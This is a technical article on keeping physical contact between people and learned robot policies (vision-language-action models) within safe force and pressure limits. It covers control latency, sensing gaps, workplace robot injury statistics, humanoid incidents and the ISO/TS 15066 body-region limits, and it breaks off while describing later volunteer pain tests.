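# Safe physical contact for learned robot policies with little sense of touch

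## Robots, contact and the sense of touch

Contact safety in robotics is concerned with keeping the forces and pressures that a robot exerts on a person below the level that causes pain or injury. Fences kept people away from most industrial robots, but robots that hand over tools, clear tables or help patients out of chairs work without them. More and more of these robots are controlled by a learned policy, a program that turns sensor readings into motion commands and is trained on data rather than written by hand. Nearly all of them have cameras and joint-angle sensors, but few have anything like a touch-sensitive skin. Cameras and joint-angle sensors don't measure force or pressure, which are the quantities that safety limits restrict.

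### From a camera image to a motor torque

Many learned policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers take a vision-language model, a neural network that relates images to text, and train it further until it outputs robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the usual notation:

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

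The observation $o_t$ contains the camera images $I_t$, the language instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's own joint state $q_t$, but not force. The policy $\pi$ uses this observation to produce an action chunk $A_t$, a sequence of $H$ future actions computed at once. Some research policies add force to the observation. *TaF-VLA* (2026) describes one such policy and calls the standard kind "force-blind".

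Force is usually missing from the output too. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey that compares robot control with the nervous system, reports that in nearly all VLA work the action is a position, given as joint angles or as the place and orientation of the hand. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical large model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters. It takes up to four camera views, the joint angles and a text prompt, and returns a chunk of 50 future steps. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 steps before the model starts on a new chunk, which makes two or three chunks a second. Smaller set-ups run at similar rates. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a five-joint arm received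 ten joint targets at a time, covering about a third of a second of motion, and early diagnostics showed 3.38 complete cycles a second.

Between the policy and the motors sits a much faster and much simpler program. For each joint it computes

$$\tau = K_p(q_{\text{des}} - q) + K_d(\dot q_{\text{des}} - \dot q)$$

where $q_{\text{des}}$ is the angle that the policy asked for, $q$ the angle that the sensor reads, and the dots mark speeds. The output $\tau$ is a torque. This is proportional-derivative (PD) control, and it runs up to 1,000 times a second. Some robots put another layer in between. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with a slow network for language and planning, a second network that issues joint targets 200 times a second, and a third that turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second.

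The gap between the two rates matters when the robot hits somebody. Suppose a collision begins just after the cameras take the picture for the current chunk. With the longer setting of π0.7, half a second passes before the next inference starts. Inference may then take up to 240 milliseconds, the longest delay that the developers simulated in training. Almost three quarters of a second can therefore pass before any command reflects the collision, and in that time the motor controller runs about 740 cycles with the old targets.

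Developers can shorten the wait by speeding up inference. *IMLE-VLA* (2026) reports 55 inference passes a second on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 15 for the standard version of an earlier Physical Intelligence model. But *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) describes a trade-off: a robot that executes more of each chunk moves more smoothly but reacts more slowly. When *DAM-VLA* (2026) went from 8 to 17 new chunks a second, the robot became more reactive, but less fluid and slower at its task. The developers kept 8 as the default.

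### What the robot measures

The table lists the sensors roughly in order of how often a robot has them.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible shape, position and motion | Force, and anything hidden behind the hand or arm |
| Joint encoder | Angle of each joint, and from that its speed | Whether an obstacle, friction or a heavy load makes the joint lag |
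| Motor current | Effort of each motor | How much of the effort goes into friction and into moving the arm itself |
| Joint torque sensor | Torque passing from the gearbox into the next link | Where on the arm the contact is |
| Wrist force/torque sensor | Total force and twist passing through the wrist | Contact on the forearm or elbow, and the area that carries the force |
| Tactile sensor | Where and how hard something presses on the covered surface | Contact on every bare surface |

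Cameras are unreliable at the moment of contact. *Never Too Late for Force* (2026) gives two examples. A robot folding a thin towel could not determine from its wrist camera whether the gripper had reached the cloth, because the camera's depth error was larger than the cloth's thickness. Another robot, pushing a book into a shelf, sometimes kept pushing after the book had reached the back. People also struggle with vision alone. Zhang and Deng cite experiments in which volunteers with anaesthetised fingertips gripped some objects far too hard and dropped others, even though they could see their hands.

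A motor draws more current when it pushes harder, so current can be used to estimate force without a separate sensor. According to Zhang and Deng, this gives a poor estimate of outside force in a conventional industrial arm, because the gearbox's high reduction ratio multiplies friction and the motor's own inertia.

Purpose-built sensors do better. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains their common principle: a small elastic part bends or twists under load, strain gauges on it convert the deformation into a voltage, and a calibration converts the voltage into newtons or newton-metres. A joint torque sensor registers gravity and the arm's own acceleration as well as contact, so software has to subtract the torque that a model of the arm predicts for the first two. The "external torque" that a robot reports is therefore often partly calculated. On the Franka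 arm in *Generative Action-Chunk Sampling for Adaptive Stiffness Control in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), the force input came from the manufacturer's dynamics model rather than a direct measurement of contact force.

A wrist sensor barely detects a gripper squeezing a person's finger. The two jaws push with equal force in opposite directions, so the forces cancel before they reach the wrist. The sensor reads close to zero even though the finger takes the full force of the grip.

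Only tactile sensors measure contact where it happens, but most robot hands that have them leave the palm and all but the tips of the fingers uncovered. Figure's humanoid can detect about three grams on a fingertip, but the listed inputs to its policy include no touch sensors elsewhere on the body. In Zhang and Deng's comparison of tactile sensors, camera-based gel pads resolve details of tens of micrometres but update only 30 to 60 times a second, piezoelectric films detect fast vibration but not steady pressure, and the cheapest arrays measure only force perpendicular to the surface. The soft layer that makes a pad sensitive also wears out long before the electronics under it.

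### How a position command becomes a force

A policy that outputs only positions can press very hard without any command to press. Take a single direction of motion and treat the arm with its controller as a spring of stiffness $K$, one end fixed to the hand and the other to the target. If a surface holds the hand still, the steady force is

$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{actual}})$$

If the target position is 5 cm behind the surface, an arm with a low stiffness setting of 1,000 N/m presses with 50 N. At 20,000 N/m, the same error produces 1,000 N, about the weight of a 100 kg person, unless the motors reach their torque limit first. A joint that delivers at most 40 N·m, with a lever of half a metre to the contact point, pushes with no more than 80 N. The torque limit is a real, though accidental, protection on a small hobby arm, but a large industrial arm reaches its limit only at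 forces far too high to be safe.

If a chunk moves the hand's target position at 0.25 m/s and someone's arm blocks the hand, the target is 5 cm past the point of contact after 0.2 seconds. By then, π0.7 would be ten steps into a chunk, with at least five still to execute. The motor controller has no information to distinguish a person from a stiff drawer, and it raises the torque as the gap between the hand and its target grows until, as Zhang and Deng put it, "something yields or a limit trips".

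Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the effect on inexpensive arms by pressing them against a digital scale. Force rose nearly in proportion to the distance between commanded and actual position, with a coefficient of determination ($R^2$) above 0.95 in every direction and pose tested. However, the stiffness $K$ changed by 60% sideways and 81% vertically between a contracted and an extended pose, so a single value is not reliable across a robot's workspace. Geometry accounts for much of this change. A joint with rotational stiffness $k$ and a lever arm $r$ produces a stiffness of $k/r^2$ at the hand, so 250 N·m/rad gives 1,000 N/m at half a metre and 4,000 N/m at a quarter of a metre.

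In the same experiments, Xu and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations in which a person steered the robot by remote control. One task was to press a stiff button on a microwave oven. Policies that learned to copy where the robot's arm had gone stopped at the button's surface and failed in all 20 attempts. Policies that copied the operator's commanded positions, which lay beyond the surface, succeeded in 14 or 18 of 20 attempts, depending on the type of model. Tasks thus often need a target inside a solid object, and good training data teaches the policy to produce one, but the command looks the same whether that object is a button or a person's forearm.

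Without force readings, the policy also has little information to correct itself with. *ForceFlow* (2026) compared a policy that received force readings with a version that did not, over 20 trials. The version without them produced abnormal force spikes when it first made contact and applied too much force throughout tasks that required sustained contact. When it stamped paper, it did not adjust to the thickness of the stack.

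Engineers can make the spring soft on purpose. Impedance control makes the robot behave like a chosen spring and damper around its target:

$$F = K(x_{\text{des}} - x) + D(\dot x_{\text{des}} - \dot x)$$

The controller measures the hand's speed and its distance from the target, and computes the force that a spring of stiffness $K$ and a damper of strength $D$ would exert. It converts that force into joint torques through $\tau = J^{\top}F$, where the matrix $J$ relates joint speeds to hand speed. Engineers can choose $K$ separately for each direction, for example stiff along a slot and soft across it. The joints must deliver the commanded torque, which in practice requires either torque sensors in the joints or a backdrivable transmission. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) defines backdrivability as the ability of outside forces to move the joint. Stiff industrial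 arms get a similar result through admittance control, in which a wrist sensor measures the push and the controller shifts the position target by the amount that a spring would have given way. Such an arm therefore yields only to contact that the wrist sensor detects.

The spring law is reasonably accurate on hardware. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) reports tests with stiffness settings from 100 to 2,000 N/m. Fitting a straight line to the measured forces and positions recovered the stiffness at each setting. Over that range, a 5 cm position error produces a force of between 5 and 100 N.

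Low stiffness reduces the force per centimetre of error but does not cap the total. At 300 N/m, a target 30 cm away still produces 90 N. *CompVLA* (2026) uses this relation deliberately. Its policy predicts both a stiffness and a shift of the target that together produce the force the task needs, so an error in either prediction becomes an error in force. Soft control is also less common than its advantages would suggest. Shan and colleagues reviewed 53 robot-learning papers that all use touch or force, and list 13 under position control and 10 under impedance control. Where a paper names no controller, position commands commonly go straight to the robot.

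### What happens to the person

The spring law describes a steady push, but a moving robot that hits someone first produces an impact. Safety engineers distinguish between transient and quasi-static contact. Transient contact is a short impact after which the body part is free to move away, and its peak force depends mostly on speed and the masses involved. In quasi-static contact, the robot presses or clamps a body part that may be unable to move away, such as a hand between the gripper and a table. The force then lasts as long as the robot's target position stays the same.

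Collisions and clamping call for different reactions. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a robot that retracts after a collision but uses a separate manoeuvre for clamping. In collisions with its moving platform, retraction kept the peak force at 70 N. Contact ended after 55 milliseconds with the softest setting and after about 100 milliseconds with the stiffest. Such a collision would usually be over before a VLA that replans two or three times a second took its next picture. Clamping persists, so the VLA could in principle respond to it if it were detectable from the images or joint angles.

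The effect of contact on tissue depends on both force and pressure, which is force per area, so a limit has to cover both. A force of 50 N spread over 10 cm² of padding produces 5 N/cm², while the same force on a corner of 0.25 cm² produces 200 N/cm². *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) adds that severity also depends on which part of the body is exposed and how much room the person has to recoil. It gives a premature infant as an example of a person for whom general limits are inadequate.

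Pain is also distinct from injury. A slow, blunt push on a healthy adult usually hurts well before it causes damage, so the onset of pain is a cautious substitute for the injury threshold, which researchers may not test on volunteers. This substitute does not work for patients who are sedated or have nerve damage, or for a fast blow to the eye, which can cause injury before the person feels pain.

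Avoiding all contact would settle the matter if contact were always unwanted. In a handover, two parties hold the same object and feel each other's pull through it. Care work goes further. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, built a humanoid that shakes hands under a 5 N limit, hugs people and supports someone rising from a chair with its hand, elbow and shoulder at once. They note that most recent policies trained by trial and error in simulation do the reverse, tracking their planned motion rigidly and suppressing outside forces. Pagliarani and colleagues see a risk on either side, since a robot that only avoids contact may halt or withdraw so often that nobody can work with it. For wanted contact they would bound the consequences, and they express the bound as a margin:

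$$\rho_F = 1 - \frac{F_c}{F_c^{\max}}$$

Here $F_c$ is the contact force and $F_c^{\max}$ is the injury limit, the highest force allowed for that person and body part. The robot stays within the limit as long as $\rho_F$ is above zero. A robot with only cameras and joint encoders cannot directly measure $F_c$, and it can look up $F_c^{\max}$ only if it has correctly recognised the person and the body part it is touching.

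## What injury records show about robots hurting people

Before choosing a force limit, a safety engineer lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, and injury records are one place to start. Three US studies cover workplace robot injuries in some detail, one each for deaths, severe injuries and insurance claims. Most of their cases involve fixed industrial arms. The evidence on humanoids around the public so far consists of news reports and a lawsuit.

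### Deaths at work

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne found them in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a US government register of work-related deaths compiled from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and official investigations. The register had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part.

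In 25 of the 41 cases, running machinery caught or compressed the victim. The register lists only five as "struck by" an object. From the case descriptions, Layne counted 32 cases of direct contact with a robot moving under its own power, which the article calls strikes. The categories overlap, since an arm that swings into someone and pins them against another machine fits both.

At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Seventeen descriptions include the specific task, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne describes several investigated cases in which the robot still had power. In one, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was pulling debris from it. In the first known US case, in 1979, a robot arm hit and killed a worker at a car plant and kept running, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes.

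A robot with a learned policy also gets stuck, and in a home its owner will probably reach in to free it. Once the obstruction is gone, the policy may respond to the next camera image by resuming the task while the owner's hand is still in the gripper. A hazard list limited to normal operation would leave out this hazard.

Layne thinks 41 deaths is probably an undercount, because the search depended on a few keywords and on how each death was described. The descriptions also improved over time. They mention maintenance in 42% of cases from the first 13 years and 73% from the last 13, so the total of 24 deaths during maintenance is a minimum. The register covers only deaths at work, so it excludes people killed by robots at home or at public shows.

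### Severe injuries

US employers must report a work injury to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) if it leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

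Sanders and colleagues conclude that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. This is hard for a robot that relies on cameras, which may detect a nearby person but miss a finger behind the gripper. Sanders and colleagues also recommend that the robot's response to contact should aim to prevent finger amputations, and they ask for more structured and detailed accident descriptions.

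The share of amputations in these results is high partly because of the reporting rule. An employer has to report a lost fingertip even if the worker goes home the same day, but not a bruise or a cut that needs stitches.

### Insurance claims in Ohio

Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) also included minor injuries in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They ran a keyword search on the records of the state insurer, which covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers. Three reviewers checked each of the 2,399 matches, leaving 1,076 claims. In 85% of these, the worker missed no more than seven days of work.

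Open wounds and bruises made up 42% of the 1,516 diagnoses. There were 38 crushing injuries and 34 injuries inside the skull. Amputations numbered fewer than five, in sharp contrast to the OSHA reports. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

Both Layne and Suresh and colleagues used the same federal classification of injury events, which allows a rough comparison between deaths and claims.

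| Event | US deaths, 1992–2017 | Ohio claims, 2001–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in or compressed by equipment | 25 (61%) | 144 (13%) |
| Struck by an object or equipment | 5 (12%) | 301 (28%) |
| Struck against an object or equipment | 0 | 165 (15%) |
| Transportation incident | 6 (15%) | 11 (1%) |
| Overexertion, or a fall, slip or trip | Not listed separately | 336 (31%) |
| Other | 5 (12%) | 119 (11%) |
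| Total | 41 | 1,076 |

Being caught by equipment accounts for about one in eight claims but three in five deaths. The claims and deaths come from datasets that cover different places and years, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is large enough to suggest that crushing deserves more attention than its share of claims implies. "Struck against" means that the person moved into the object, so a sharp corner can cause an injury even when the robot is standing still. A limit on contact force would do little to prevent the nearly one-third of claims that involved falls or overexertion, such as a back strained by lifting robot parts.

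According to the Ohio study's abstract, 75.7% of claims, or 815, involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications" in a shared workspace. These are better understood as accidents in which someone was working with or near a robot of unknown design than as injuries caused by robots designed to work without fences. The reviewers had only one to three sentences about each accident, and they coded a claim as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding, all of which conventional industrial robots also do. In 590 claims the reviewers could not determine whether the robot had a cage, and in another 150 it had one. The claims also go back to 2001, before the safety standards for collaborative arms, which Suresh and colleagues date to 2012 and 2016.

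Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but fewer factory workers or a lower tendency to file claims could produce the same decline. The researchers also describe a rise in service-sector claims, from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, but it is not statistically significant.

Under-reporting probably affects the Ohio data more than the register of deaths. Most very large employers in the state insure themselves, so they do not appear in the data. Layne found that robot deaths were concentrated among large employers, many of them in vehicle manufacturing, so the data could be missing many claims. Some workers also never file a claim because they fear retaliation or do not understand the system.

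### No rates, and no record of the software

None of these studies supports a statement such as "one injury per million robot-hours". Such a rate needs a denominator:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{injuries}}{\text{number of robots} \times \text{hours that each one runs}}$$

The studies count injuries, but their data do not include how many robots were running or for how long, so the same count could reflect very different injury rates. Ohio, for example, averaged 54 claims a year. If the insured workplaces had 5,000 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year, that would be 2.7 claims per million robot-hours. With 20,000 robots, it would be about 0.7. Both robot counts are invented for illustration. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate a rate per worker, because many employers lacked reliable staff numbers.

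Even a correct injury rate per robot-hour would be hard to apply to a household robot. A caged welding arm may run for thousands of hours a year with nobody in reach, then injure someone during a ten-minute repair. A robot that clears tables spends much of its working time within reach of people. It would be better to count injuries per hour that people and robots spend near each other, but those hours are harder to record.

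The studies also don't show whether a learned policy was controlling the robot. The Ohio reviewers recorded whether the robot was mobile, caged, powered and collaborative, but not how its software produced the motion. The register of deaths removes brand names from its descriptions. Suresh and colleagues recommend that injury reports include the robot's model number. This would help investigators, but it wouldn't identify the type of control software, because the same arm can run either a hand-written program or a learned policy. All three datasets also end by 2022, before vision-language-action models came into wider use.

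Studies from other countries fill few of these gaps. Suresh and colleagues list earlier studies of robot accidents from Germany, Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Finland. According to Layne, OSHA cites findings from Japan and Sweden that many robot injuries happen during maintenance, repair, testing, setup and programming, which is consistent with the US deaths. Suresh and colleagues also cite research showing that injury rates in developing countries rose in the first years of robot use and fell later as safety regulation took hold. In the German study, exposure to robots was associated with a 4% decline in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% decline in disability. Robots prevent some injuries by taking over dangerous work, and accident records don't include those.

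### Humanoids among the public

In early June 2026 a video circulated of a humanoid robot kicking a small boy in the stomach at a tourist park in Xinjiang, in north-west China. The robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, weighs about 32 kg and was performing a spinning kick for a crowd. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reported that the boy doubled over and collapsed but was not seriously injured.

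The humanoid robot that kicked a boy in the stomach during a show was most likely performing a choreographed move. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes such shows as displays of programmed moves and writes that the boy had leaned in close during the kick. The boy's parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Both accounts can be true, since an operator can start a stored routine with a button. Neither suggests that a learned policy selected the kick. A learned policy may still have controlled the robot's balance and motion tracking, which developers often train in simulation, but the reports do not describe that software.

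Lim puts the force of a G1 kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object. This figure is unverified, and the comparison confuses weight with impact: 100 N is roughly what a 10 kg object weighs at rest. The force of a kick depends on how fast the leg moves, how much mass is behind it and how far the body gives way. If a leg acts like a 2 kg mass, moves at 4 m/s and stops within 4 cm, the average force is

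$$F = \frac{mv^2}{2d} = \frac{2 \times 4^2}{2 \times 0.04} = 400\ \text{N}$$

and the peak is higher. These inputs are guesses too, but they show how far off the published number could be. Only a measurement on the robot would settle it.

Lim mentions two other cases. In March 2026 a G1 swung its arm during a dance routine at a festival in Shanxi Province and injured a child. At a "Robot Olympics" in China, a robot left its track and collided with a spectator. Both cases come from brief mentions in a single news article, so they are weak evidence about details such as force or control.

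In both G1 cases, a child was within reach of a robot performing a routine. A stored routine can hurt someone without any fault, because it can run the same way whether the space is empty or occupied. According to the subtitle of Prada's article, unnamed engineers called the robot's behaviour "as intended". If they are right, the failure was letting spectators stand within reach of a robot that could not detect them in time. A barrier would have helped regardless of how the robot produced its motion.

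### The suit against Figure AI

The most detailed public claims about impact forces from a humanoid come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure dismissed several safety concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). A funding round had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the suit (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

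The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) describes the complaint in more detail. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep. In another alleged incident, a robot came within two feet (about 60 cm) of kicking a person in the head. Gruendel also accuses the company of dropping a certification for the emergency stop and of removing a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

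A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel had been "terminated for poor performance" and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says that when the company fired him, a few weeks after a positive review and a raise, it gave "change in business direction" as the reason. Figure had not yet filed a response when these reports appeared in November 2025, and it is unclear what has happened in the case since then.

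Even if the allegations are accurate, "20 times the pain threshold" is hard to use. Pain thresholds differ between parts of the body, and the published accounts do not give the force in newtons, the contact area or the robot's speed. They also do not identify what was controlling the robot that hit the refrigerator. It may have been Figure's Helix model, but a motor controller fault or a remote operator's mistake could also produce a punch.

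### Contacts that a safety plan must cover

Crushing accounts for most of the deaths, so it comes first. It can happen between the arm and a wall, between two links of the arm, or under a mobile robot. Stopping the robot may not be enough, since brakes that lock the joints can hold the person in place. A safety plan therefore needs a way to release a trapped person, even when nobody else is in the room.

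Striking is the most common form of contact in the Ohio claims, and the OSHA reports include fractures of the head and torso. The plan should cover the robot's arms and legs and whatever it is holding. It should also allow for people who step into the robot's path without warning, as children do, and people who walk into a robot that is standing still.

Pinching has to be considered separately because a small force on a small area can do serious damage. Fingers can be pinched in the gripper or in the gaps between moving links. A wrist force/torque sensor barely registers a gripper's pinch, so the plan cannot rely on it to detect one.

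Injury records include few cases of falling robots, as they come mostly from machines bolted to the floor. A 32 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 65 cm releases about 200 joules, and force limits on its arms do not reduce that energy. Cutting the power, the standard emergency response for a fixed arm, can itself make a legged robot fall. A safety plan for a humanoid has to specify where it may walk and how it gets to the ground safely after a fault.

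Dropped loads are probably among the "struck by" claims, but the Ohio study does not count them separately. A 2 kg object that falls one metre lands at about 4.4 m/s with 20 joules of energy, and it may also be hot or sharp. It can fall because it slips, because the policy opens the gripper too early, or because an emergency stop cuts power to the fingers. In care work, the load may be a patient whom the robot is helping out of a chair, and a sudden loss of support can be as dangerous as too much force.

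## Choosing the force and pressure limit

Each contact on the hazard list needs a contact limit, the highest force or pressure that the robot may exert on that part of the body. Engineers usually look up the limit in a 2016 table rather than derive it, then decide whether the table fits the robot, the person and the kind of contact. The table fits a fixed arm beside healthy adults in a factory tolerably well, but it is a poor fit for a household robot around children or frail people, for which there is no accepted table.

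### Which standard applies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. They apply to power and force limiting, a mode of operation in which a robot may touch people as long as it stays within the limits. The other modes rely on stopping the robot, keeping it at a distance or letting a person guide it by hand.

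In February 2025 ISO issued new editions of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the limits were carried over unchanged into Annex M of Part 2. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that both parts became harmonised standards in the European Union on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can now presume that the product meets the matching requirements of the Machinery Directive, which the EU Machinery Regulation is due to replace.

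The 2025 edition did change what counts as collaborative, which is now the application rather than the robot. Zanella and colleagues connect this change with a common belief that "cobots" are safe by design, which leads companies to take too few precautions. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether an inherently safe robot is still acceptable when it handles a knife. This is harder to answer in advance for a learned policy, because a conventional application has a known tool and path, while a general-purpose policy may pick up a sponge and then a pair of scissors. Unless something restricts what the robot can grasp, the limit has to be set for the most dangerous object within reach.

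ISO 10218 does not cover household or care robots. The scope of Part 2 excludes consumer products, healthcare, service robots to which the public has access, and the lifting or transporting of people (ISO, 2025). It also excludes hazards that arise when non-working adults have access, and hazards from moving an arm around on a mobile platform. Part 1 has much the same exclusions (ISO, 2025). On a plain reading, the standard could cover what a humanoid's arms do in a factory, but not its walking or falling.

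Two other standards are meant to fill some of these gaps. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and machines that support or carry a person. By 2025 ISO was revising it to cover service robots more widely. ISO 25785-1, still a draft in 2025, is for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively to stay upright, which includes most humanoids. Both may have changed since, so a safety engineer should check their current stage in ISO's catalogue before relying on either. If ISO 25785-1 keeps its industrial scope, the finished standard will not cover humanoids in homes. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on standards lagged behind the technology.

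A developer of a household robot can still use the industrial limits as a starting point. Meeting them does not make the robot compliant with ISO 10218, because the standard does not apply to household robots.

### The limits for each part of the body

The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) printed the full table in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) and noted that ISO/TS 15066 adopted the same values. The table has 29 points on the body, grouped into 12 regions. Each point has its own pressure limit, and each region has one force limit. Six of the regions appear here.

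| Body region | Clamping: pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping: force (N) | Free impact: pressure (N/cm²) | Free impact: force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 110 | 65 | No higher value | No higher value |
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | No higher value | No higher value |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 240–340 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 280 | 220 |
| Forearm and wrist | 180–190 | 160 | 360–380 | 320 |
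| Hand and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 380–600 | 280 |

The clamping columns apply to quasi-static contact, and the impact columns, whose values are twice as high, apply to transient contact. Under ISO/TS 15066, a contact is transient only if it lasts less than half a second, as Zanella and colleagues explain. A large vision-language-action model can take almost three quarters of a second to issue a command that reflects a collision, so a push that ends only when such a policy reacts has to meet the clamping limit.

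The doubling does not apply to the head. DGUV asks engineers to lay out the system so that the robot cannot reach a person's head, even under foreseeable misuse. If they cannot fully ensure this, they must minimize head contacts and measure the ones that remain. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. If the engineers cannot rule out clamping, it should affect only the arms and hands.

These rules depend on knowing where the robot will move. An integrator can keep a programmed path below shoulder height, but a learned policy has no fixed path. If it never reached head height in training, that is only weak evidence that it never will. The engineer has to either restrict the arm's range with a separate safety function or treat the face as a possible contact.

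When children are present, the arm's height is also a poor guide to which part of a person's body it might touch. An arm working a metre above the floor is level with an adult's abdomen and a four-year-old's face.

Force and pressure are separate tests, and DGUV counts a contact as failed if it exceeds either one. Pressure usually decides the matter for edges and corners, and force for broad or padded surfaces. A padded arm may produce almost no measurable pressure and still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe the combined limit as a line that rises with contact area and then goes flat:

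$$F_{\text{allowed}}(A) = \min(p_{\max}\,A,\; F_{\max})$$

Here $A$ is the contact area, $p_{\max}$ the pressure limit and $F_{\max}$ the force limit. For the back of the non-dominant hand, $p_{\max}$ is 190 N/cm² and $F_{\max}$ is 140 N, so the line goes flat at a contact area of 140/190, or about 0.74 cm². An edge that touches 0.3 cm² of skin may press with up to 57 N. A surface that touches 5 cm² may press with up to 140 N, about the weight of a 14 kg object.

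Zanella and colleagues suggest raising the force limit in proportion to the contact area when that area is known to exceed 1 cm², because they interpret the tabulated forces as assuming an area of at most 1 cm². This seems to conflict with DGUV's account, in which the force limit has a separate basis and applies however large the contact surface is. For a 5 cm² pad, the suggestion would permit several hundred newtons on a hand.

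The formula also assumes that pressure is even across the surface, which is rarely true. When Behrens and Pliske clamped the back of volunteers' non-dominant hands with a flat metal block of about 2 cm², the average force at the onset of pain was 44.5 N. Dividing by the area gives 23 N/cm², but pressure film on the block recorded an average peak of 147 N/cm², more than six times as much. On the forearm muscle, the peak was a little over twice the calculated pressure. Dividing force by area therefore underestimates the peak, most of all where bone lies close to the skin.

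### Where the numbers came from

The table combines three kinds of evidence, and they do not all refer to the same degree of harm.

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small angular plunger against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. According to DGUV and *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (Zimmermann, 2024), the limit for each point is the 75th percentile of the results. About three quarters of the volunteers had therefore already felt pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. Nelson Shea described the values as conservative, which may be true for injury but not if the aim is for most people to feel no pain.

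The force limits come from a literature review of 180 sources by the IFA, DGUV's research institute. DGUV describes them as thresholds for injuries below level 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where level 1 is a minor injury. For clamping, the force column therefore gives the onset of slight injury, while the pressure column gives the onset of pain, so a robot can stay within the force limit and still cause pain.

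This work began with German recommendations published in 2009 and revised by the IFA in 2011. IFA's *Occupational safety at workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010) describes how the institute derived limits for possible collision areas from medical studies and documented injuries, along with the mechanical loads that had caused them. The recommendations set limits for clamping force, impact force and pressure on a simple model of the body. Engineers could use them years before ISO/TS 15066 existed, but the recommendations depended on data that other researchers had gathered for other purposes.

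The factor of two is the least direct of the three. DGUV traces it to two earlier publications, one Japanese and one German, in which people tolerated at least twice as much load in a short impact as in sustained pressing, and usually more. The committee applied the bottom of that range to every body region except the head and face. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, later reported that the existing limits rest on a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on people. This is true of the forces and the factor of two, but not of the pressures from Mainz.

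### Later tests on volunteers

Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF ran its own experiments to replace the borrowed numbers. Behrens and Pliske report about 29,000 results from 112 volunteers in five groups. The groups did different tests, so the total overstates the evidence for any one number. Forty-one people took part in blunt clamping tests on the trunk and limbs, 40 in most of the impact tests, 20 in tests on the head, chest and abdomen, and only 11 in clamping tests with a metal block.

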